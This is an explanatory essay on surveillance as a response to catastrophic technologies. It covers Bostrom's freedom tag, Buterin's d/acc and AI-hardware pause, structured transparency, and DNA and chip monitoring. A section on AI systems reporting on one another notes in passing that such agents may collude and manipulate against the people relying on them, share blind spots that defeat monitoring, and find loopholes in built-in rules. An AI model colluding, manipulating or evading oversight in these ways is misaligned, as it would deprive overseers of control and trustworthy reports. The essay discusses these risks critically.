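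Bostrom accepted that the system's success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether officers can tell them apart from lawful activity. Somebody putting a piece of metal between two sheets of glass beside a battery would be fairly easy to recognise, but a biologist growing a dangerous virus could claim to be doing vaccine research. The system is therefore better suited to stopping the imaginary bomb than the engineered germs that Bostrom considered a more realistic danger.

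Encryption would offer little protection from the tag. Bostrom noted that the authorities would not need to crack ciphers, because they could see everything people typed or had on their screens. Brin had made the same argument in 1998, using the example of a camera above a keyboard. In Bostrom's version the camera is already there, so nobody has to choose a target or break into a room. The state would use encryption to protect its recordings of individuals, whereas Tim May had expected encryption to protect individuals from the state.

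### The $140 estimate

Bostrom wrote that if monitoring one person for a year cost around $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring 7.6 billion people at that rate would cost about $1.06 trillion, so the claim is true only if world GDP is more than $106 trillion, which depends on how one measures GDP.

| Measure of world GDP in 2018 | Approximate size | Cost as a share |
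|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $86 trillion | 1.2 per cent |
| Purchasing power parity | $130 trillion | 0.8 per cent |

The claim is therefore true at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, but false at market exchange rates. The annual cost would have to fall to about $113 for the claim to be true at market rates. Bostrom did not say which measure he meant. Market rates are better for cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

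The difference hardly affects his argument, since a country that believed the system would save civilisation would probably pay 1.2 per cent as readily as 0.8. The $140 matters more, because Bostrom assumed this figure without calculating what the tags, storage, software and staff would cost. It works out at about 1.6 cents for each hour of a person's life. Bostrom thought the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would remove much of the cost of police and prisons.

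### One hundred random citizens

In a note, Bostrom suggested that the public could do some of the reviewing. When the software found something suspicious, it would remove identifying details and send the recording to 100 citizens chosen at random. They would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether it deserved further investigation. If at least ten voted yes, the authorities would receive the version that identified the person.

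This would make it harder for a few officers to pick on their enemies, at least at that stage. It resembles David Blenkinsop's plan for neighbours to inspect one another's homes. Citizens would be watching each other rather than the officers, so it is not mutual transparency.

The threshold of ten votes also makes the result very sensitive to how suspicious people are. If each juror has a 5 per cent chance of finding a harmless recording suspicious, about 3 per cent of harmless recordings will get ten votes. If the chance is 10 per cent, about 55 per cent will. So if one person in ten distrusts anyone who prays in an unfamiliar way, more than half of the recordings of such prayer that reach a jury will go on to the police. A higher threshold would protect people better from prejudice but miss more real plots.

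### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom's conclusion was weaker than his example of the tag suggests. He wrote that his analysis gave a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason was roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He did not judge whether the reasons in favour outweighed the reasons against. He also said he would write almost nothing about the disadvantages because they were already well known, and warned readers not to infer that they were weak.

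Bostrom's argument supports only surveillance that can very reliably stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. It does not support using the same cameras to enforce laws against drugs or unpopular opinions. But it does not require the authorities to be legitimate. He wrote that, as far as the hypothesis was concerned, it would in theory be enough for one dominant superpower to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency.

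Many people took the argument as a recommendation. Bostrom presented it at the TED conference in Vancouver on 17 April 2019. According to *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he "argued in favour of mass surveillance". By contrast, a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that Bostrom called mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions.

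The commenter was closer to the text, but made the claim too narrow. Bostrom also wrote that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general ability to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. He argued that it might need to build this system before anyone invented such a weapon. A scientist might publish a discovery one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

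Bostrom suggested building the system in advance and using only a small part of its power until an emergency. He acknowledged that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", which a bad government could switch on at any time. The system might help despots prevent rebellions, or let an intolerant majority deny refuge to people with unusual lives or beliefs. But he argued that building it carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if frightened governments would otherwise build a worse one during a crisis. Even if the risk rose overall, he thought it might be worth accepting.

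That comparison assumes that the careful system would prevent the careless one. But a government that already has cameras in every home could remove the safeguards during a crisis, without waiting years for the equipment.

Bostrom proposed structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. He thought clever institutional design, machine learning and cryptography might make a system effective at its official task and "somewhat resistant" to abuse. He left the design to later researchers, and admitted that even a good system might have hidden flaws or inspire copies that lacked democratic safeguards.

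Bostrom recommended starting with much smaller steps. Governments could track dangerous biological materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, improve protection for whistle-blowers, and pay for disease monitoring and better air filters. Another note suggested that in some emergencies only people on a list "of heightened concern" might have to wear the tag. These measures would intrude on far fewer people, but Bostrom thought they would cover only some of the dangers and might not work for long.

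### Influence or resemblance?

Some parts of the connection between the 1990s transhumanist mailing lists and Bostrom's "freedom tag" are better supported by evidence than others.

Bostrom took the basic problem, and the assumption about one person in a million, from his own posts of 1997. Dan Clemmensen had raised the idea of surveillance of the whole population in a reply at the time. Bostrom had the chance to learn the idea there, although he did not credit Clemmensen and could easily have thought of it himself.

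Bostrom also stayed in contact with people from those circles. He presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and thanked Hanson, Bill Joy and Freitas. In 2019 he thanked Sandberg and Eric Drexler.

Brin clearly influenced Bostrom's earlier texts. Bostrom cited him in 2002, endorsing his main proposal, and again in 2009. He did not cite Brin in the 2019 paper, though he did cite a book by Andy Greenberg about WikiLeaks and the cypherpunks when he wrote that instant, anonymous publication on the internet had made scientific secrets harder to keep. The paper's remark about ciphers resembles Brin's keyboard argument, but it follows so naturally from putting a camera on everyone's neck that the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

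Bostrom did not explain why he no longer mentioned two-way transparency. One likely reason is that he had become more concerned about what he called information hazards, harm that comes from spreading true information. If the public could watch every recording, it could also learn from the biologist who was growing the virus. Structured transparency avoids this by showing each person as little as possible. But it also prevents ordinary citizens from checking for themselves what the freedom officers are doing, which Brin's proposal was meant to let them do.

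### The Extropians' list in April 2019

Subscribers to the successor to the old Extropians list discussed the idea on 22 April, five days after the TED talk. BillK (2019), in *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, quoted an article about the paper from the online magazine *Inverse*. The article gave the $140 as the price of a tag, but Bostrom had meant the cost of monitoring one person for a year. BillK asked whether this might be "another reason for the Great Silence", the puzzling absence of signs of other civilisations. He did not say whether he thought they had destroyed themselves or had stagnated under surveillance. Brin, who trained as an astronomer, had used the phrase as the title of a 1983 paper on that puzzle, but BillK did not mention him.

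Dan TheBookMan (2019) replied about half an hour later. He linked to his books under the name Dan Ust, and is almost certainly the Daniel Ust who had argued about universal recording on the old list in 2000. He admitted he had not read the paper. "To save humanity, one has to imprison it?" he asked, and called the idea a recipe for "turn-key despotism", almost the same phrase Bostrom had used about his own proposal.

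Dan also expected a tyranny of the majority. He asked what would have happened to "sexually unconventional people" if the system had existed around 1950. In 2000 he had also worried about gay people under universal recording, but now he argued that minorities make progress towards civil rights partly by keeping a low profile, and that total surveillance would let their opponents react sooner and more forcefully. Brin had drawn the opposite lesson from gay people's success in coming out.

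In 1950 gay sex was a crime in every American state. If Bostrom's tags had existed then, they would have recorded the evidence. He could answer that his system needs to stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the legislators who had passed or kept those laws would have decided whether the police could use the recordings.

Dan preferred to send people, or their posthuman successors, to live around the solar system and beyond. No single disaster could then destroy everyone, and people elsewhere might be able to rescue Earth or resettle it. A self-sufficient colony could save the species from a plague on Earth, but it would do little for the billions of people still living there. The death of 15 per cent of them would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

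## Alternatives to one-way monitoring since 2019

Nick Bostrom's freedom tag is one-way monitoring, and others worried about cheap weapons have since looked for something better. Some would open the recordings to everyone or build defences that make attacks fail. Others would use cryptography to limit what a monitor learns, or monitor rare equipment instead of people.

### Colleagues as the watchers

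The LessWrong post *A radical transformation that we should probably undergo*, written no later than May 2020, applied David Brin's mutual transparency to Bostrom's problem. It ranked stopping "easy nukes" as the greatest benefit of a radically open society, ahead of preventing crime. In its example, somebody discovers how to make a species-ending virus with common laboratory equipment, and every government fails to notice. Biotech workers could still watch one another and see who had read about the method, who kept copies of it, who seemed unusually moody, and who had gone to the laboratory at three in the morning.

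A virologist's colleagues are much more likely than Bostrom's freedom officers to tell vaccine research from weapons work, but one of them would have to be looking at the right moment. The post lists several drawbacks of openness but omits the spread of weapon designs, which is also a problem with David Blenkinsop's public audits.

One reader of the post expected any real attempt to "get implemented exactly halfway" and spare people at the top, much as Hal Finney had feared in 1998. The author answered that a half-finished version was not the proposal, and that if the attempt failed partway, everything should be undone. That is not very reassuring, because the people who had kept their privacy would probably have to order the reversal. Another reader suggested that supporters concentrate first on exposing the powerful, which is better advice because a camera in a police station can be useful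 even if the campaign goes no further.

The author considered military secrecy a more serious obstacle. A transparent country at war would be like a chess player whose opponent can see the whole board while hiding some of his own pieces. But openness might make the country richer, and would let it prove that it was not planning an attack. The author wanted war games to test whether an open society about ten times as wealthy as a closed enemy could survive. If openness failed these tests, the author would still support the limited forms of global surveillance in Bostrom's paper.

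Brin calls the danger "small kills all", according to Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, an undated summary of one of his talks. He said Chinese intellectuals use it to argue that only a centrally controlled society can catch the anomalies that would kill everyone. Brin replied that such societies are stable but "stupid", and that 90 per cent of error detection happens between people who check one another. To stop a majority from bullying everyone else, he wanted a culture that disliked nosiness more than any other behaviour.

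This fits badly with the LessWrong example, because a colleague who asks why somebody was in the laboratory at three in the morning is being nosy. A society could require people to be inquisitive at work and still treat it as rude at home, but it would then probably miss a weapon in a garage.

### AI systems that report on one another

Brin (2024) applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Contemplating life*. He complained that experts imagine only three futures for AI, in which companies control it like feudal lords in their castles, a government controls it like a king, or it copies itself everywhere like the monster in *The Blob*. He proposed making distinct AI systems compete and "tattle" on one another's bad behaviour. He expected a superintelligent system to find loopholes in any rules built into it, as a lawyer would, so other systems of similar ability would have to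 catch it.

Brin's 2026 book on the subject describes what this would require. He published a summary of the book by the AI system Claude in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (2026), and called the summary accurate. According to the summary, each AI agent would have a distinct and lasting identity, so it could earn a reputation. Incentives would lead agents to police each other, and "disputation arenas" modelled on courts and scientific peer review would test their claims. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) reports that Brin wants a unique digital licence for every agent, and "white hat" AI to fight predatory systems on people's behalf. In a short essay that January, Brin (2026) wrote that reciprocal competition was "really the only method that ever tamed human predators".

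Such an identity would work much like a cypherpunk's nym. But somebody would also have to issue the licences, and there would have to be a way to find agents that run without one. Brin would therefore need some central authority after all, though a register of software agents is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

The agents might also cooperate against the people relying on them. The sales page for Brin's book *AiLIEN MINDS* warns that AI systems given "agency" will "collude and manipulate for advantage". Even without collusion, the agents might share the same weaknesses. If ten independent monitors each miss a plot half the time, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases. Ten copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time. Using distinct systems, as Brin insists, helps with shared weaknesses, but those systems may still benefit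 from colluding.

Competition also requires competitors to stay fairly evenly matched. An interview with the programmer Vitalik Buterin by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, discusses the possibility that whoever made a sudden leap, such as discovering nanotechnology or increasing computing power a hundredfold, could quickly find all the other improvements and take over. No rival would then be strong enough to enforce a complaint. Bostrom had raised the same problem about nanotechnology in 1997.

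AI systems could help catch dangerous people without policing each other. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that systems working inside companies will have access to evidence of misconduct, because they can read files, staff messages and the logs of human users. It says developers could probably train them to investigate and report what they found. An AI system helping a biologist would see more of the work than a colleague would. But the biologist could not watch the system in return, so the monitoring would be one-way unless outsiders could check what the system reported and to whom.

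### Defence with nobody in charge

Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make weapons less effective so that there is less need to watch everybody. He set out this idea, which he called "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. People would speed up technologies that protect against attack, and choose ones that do not give more power to a central authority.

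*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the political argument in Buterin's essay. Buterin thought that free government does best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He feared that AI and modern surveillance would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, keep "an iron fist over an entire country". A government could let a protest go ahead and quietly pursue the participants afterwards.

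In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) opposed centralised approaches to safety, such as the freedom tag, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cited the possibility that government-funded research had caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

He illustrated his alternative with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. In this scenario, wastewater monitoring and social media analysis have already helped to stop two pandemics. When a new virus appears, laboratories sequence it, and a software update lets pocket air testers recognise it. Ventilation and filters remove much of the virus from indoor air. People put on a mask if their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. When 60 per cent of people do so, the outbreak dies away within two months.

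Suppose that people who follow the advice infect nobody, while the other 40 per cent still spread the virus. The average case then leads to less than one new case only if it would have led to fewer than 2.5 without the advice. Filters might keep infections below that level for a virus like the original Covid strain. Measles can infect 12 or more people per case where nobody is immune, so filters would have to prevent about four-fifths of infections before the advice could contain it. An engineered virus that spread for weeks before anyone sequenced it would be even harder to contain.

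Cryptography serves a different purpose in Buterin's story than in Tim May's plans for crypto anarchy. In the story, thousands of people share readings from their air testers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, help keep the data from leaking. So does differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals in statistics. Buterin hopes such protections will make people willing to contribute to a common defence.

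Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling. AI safety researchers told him that filters and vaccines would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might arrive in three, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, they argued, people would have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protection. Buterin proposed two temporary measures in response. The milder one would make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and perhaps also the owners of equipment an AI hijacked. Liability would give companies a reason to secure their computers but, like Conrad Schneiker's competing insurers, it is poorly suited to risks of extinction. Buterin also accepted that it would not restrain armies. His stronger measure was a way to pause most of the world's AI hardware.

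The defences also need money. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in his notes that markets supply too little safety, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. He thought Buterin had left this key problem open. Buterin's 2025 essay proposes "deep funding", which may be a good way to divide money but still needs somebody to provide it. Jurors answer small questions about which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models fill in the other comparisons, and the system divides the money according to the models that best match the jurors. Buterin prefers small questions because people answer large ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number saved was 2,000 or 200,000.

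Buterin developed the idea further in a later essay. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he argued that every serious project needs a plan for preventing power from concentrating inside it, as well as a plan for funding.

Several people from the 1990s debates have taken a similar position. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), a Foresight Institute book, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson proposed "multipolar active shields", a version of Eric Drexler's defensive machines in which many parties keep watch and no single one is in control. They were particularly hopeful about computer security, because programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets its specification.

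No similar proof exists for the human body, and a secure computer does not protect its owner from a biological virus. A defence has to work against every kind of weapon that could kill billions, because an attacker needs only one that gets through. Even if Buterin's programme fell short of that, it would still save many lives, since filters and better vaccines also work against natural diseases.

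### A yes or no from encrypted data

Andrew Trask and colleagues set out a general framework for structured transparency, Bostrom's proposed safeguard, in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, first published in 2020. Drexler is among the authors of the later version. They began with three difficulties in sharing information:

- Someone who receives a copy can use it for anything, including purposes the owner never agreed to.
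- Facts come in bundles. A driving licence that proves its holder's age also reveals an address.
- An authority that prevents misuse needs another authority to supervise it, and so on without end.

Their framework has five requirements for a system. It should process information without exposing it, and its output should not let anyone work out more than intended. Users should be able to check that the input is genuine and that the system has processed it correctly. The last requirement, "flow governance", is that the right people should control the rules, so that no one can quietly change what the system reveals.

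A simplified check on orders for synthetic DNA shows how a system can meet the first two requirements. A company wants to know whether an order appears on a list of dangerous sequences. It must keep the order secret from outsiders, and whoever maintains the list doesn't want to publish it because attackers could use it as a guide. Suppose a public rule turns each sequence into a number, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The list contains one sequence, whose number is 3, and a keyholder has a secret key, 5.

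The keyholder raises 3 to the power of 5, which gives 243, and keeps the remainder, 13. The company receives a list containing only 13. To disguise its order, the company squares the order's number and asks the keyholder to raise the result to the power of 5. The company then raises the reply to the power of 6, which undoes the squaring because the powers of these numbers repeat every eleven steps and 2 × 6 is one more than 11.

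| Step | Dangerous order (3) | Harmless order (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Company squares the number and sends it | 9 | 16 |
| Keyholder raises it to the power of 5 and returns it | 8 | 6 |
| Company raises the reply to the power of 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Does it match the list? | Yes | No |

The keyholder sees 9 or 16 but does not know which power the company used, so it cannot work out the order. The company learns whether its order matches, but cannot turn 13 back into 3 without the key. The company could try every possibility with numbers this small, so real systems use enormous ones. The keyholder can also limit the number of questions to stop anyone from discovering the list by guessing. If two keyholders each hold part of the key, neither can answer a question or add to the list alone. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses a more elaborate method of this kind and looks for dangerous sequences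 as short as 30 letters.

The same computation would work equally well with a list of banned books. Cryptography can guarantee that a monitor learns only the answer to an agreed question, but not that the question is ethical. Trask and colleagues propose dividing control of the rules, for instance among keyholders who must all agree to a change. This offers real protection against one corrupt official but much weaker protection against a government that can threaten every keyholder, so some keyholders should live in other countries.

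False information can also lead to a false answer. The check works for DNA because the company has to know what it is making. The wearer of a freedom tag has no comparable need to report their activities honestly, so software would first have to interpret the video. Encryption would protect people's privacy during that interpretation but would not make it more accurate.

### Watching DNA orders

DNA screening monitors a service that a weapon maker might need, not the whole population. A 2024 United States government framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their orders. The companies had to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and verify that customers had a legitimate use for dangerous sequences. The framework planned to lower the length to 50 nucleotides in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump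 told officials to revise or replace the framework. In 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in *AI #171*, describing it as an "easy call".

Voluntary screening had performed badly. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had shipped them. Better software could catch many such disguises, but it could not help with companies that did not screen at all, so a law covering every seller would be a large improvement.

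Cheaper technology is a more lasting problem. Laboratories can already buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, and a buyer with a good enough machine would no longer need to order DNA. Manufacturers could build the check into the machine, like the locks that Anders Sandberg expected on assemblers. An expert might get around it, but each additional skill an attacker needs reduces the number who can succeed, and a delay gives people time to improve vaccines and air filters.

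### Watching AI chips

Large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could count the chips more easily than they could inspect software. They would want to do this because no state wants to slow down while a rival continues. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, described a mathematical model of two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin both. If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop. But each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the danger grows while they wait, so they may stop too late.

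Buterin's hardware pause would avoid having to decide whom to trust with an exemption. He wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. It would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer laptops.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three has no military connection.
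3. The same signatures work for every device, so the signers can authorise all of them or none. They have no practical way to exempt a favoured country or its army.
4. Inspectors visit sites at random to check that the secure chips are in place.

The signers would learn nothing about what anyone was computing, so the scheme would be far less intrusive than the freedom tag. But any one signer could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, whether from caution, by mistake or under government pressure.

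A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, would require much more inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, outlines a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, leading AI chips of 2023, would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors could demand access to places where they suspected hidden chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested an even lower limit, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best 2024 chips unmonitored.

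The limit of 16 chips becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. If each chip manages about 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level was falling by a factor of roughly three each year. After four years at that rate, a system that once needed 10^24 calculations would need about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 18 days.

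Scher and colleagues recognised that advances could undermine the treaty, so they wanted to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules harder to verify. Enforcing that ban would mean monitoring researchers as well as their equipment. This would affect far fewer people than Bostrom's tag, but it shows how falling costs can bring the monitoring of people back into a scheme meant to monitor machines.

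Buterin accepted the same limit on his own plan. He wrote that anything possible on a supercomputer would probably be possible on a laptop five years later. If that means going from 10,000 processors to one, the computing power required would fall by a factor of about 6.3 each year. Progress would cancel out a 90 per cent cut in available computing power after about 15 months, and a 99 per cent cut after 30. He therefore saw the pause only as a way to gain time for better defences, though he thought a year or two could be valuable if people used it well.

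### What to detect and whom to trust

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives an encouraging example of how a scarce material can limit the spread of a weapon. Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb was alarmingly simple to design. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Plutonium remained hard to get, so this knowledge did not make bombs available to everyone.

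Nielsen also explains why controls on plutonium may not keep working. He estimated that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs only around $50,000 at wholesale prices, so obtaining the energy is not what makes nuclear weapons difficult to build. If somebody found an easier way to release that energy, the controls might suddenly become useless.

A monitor may not know what to look for. Nielsen imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is almost unknown and the sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. A little oxygen and a strong spark might start a fire that spread across the planet. He had not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, the inhabitants would have no reason to control sparks until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone who understood it could start the fire.

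DNA screening and chip limits depend on anticipating the danger, because officials must first put a sequence on a list or choose a threshold. Universal recording would at least preserve evidence of something nobody had thought to prohibit, though perhaps only after the harm had begun. Defences such as sealed buildings and separate settlements do better because they can protect people from some dangers that nobody has identified.

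Nielsen thought Bostrom's surveillance system was too Orwellian to accept without extreme hesitation, but he wanted to know whether a better one was possible. He proposed research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provably" he meant very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He was encouraged that existing surveillance agencies could improve, since they had little outside oversight, rarely divided their work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition.

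Competition may be the hardest of these to arrange. Nielsen himself wrote that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing, and if several agencies competed to watch the same people, each might want its own copy of the recordings. Dividing a cryptographic key among them would be safer, because they could check one another without each holding everything. Oversight would still depend on somebody outside the system who could find out what it was doing and stop it.

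Nielsen was puzzled that Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, had done so little harm with the information. He found the usual explanations, including that Apple cannot put him in prison, only partly convincing. But that difference matters a great deal for monitoring meant to stop a mass murderer, because such a system would need the power to arrest people. Bruce Schneier objected to mutual transparency on the grounds that information is most valuable to those who already have such power.
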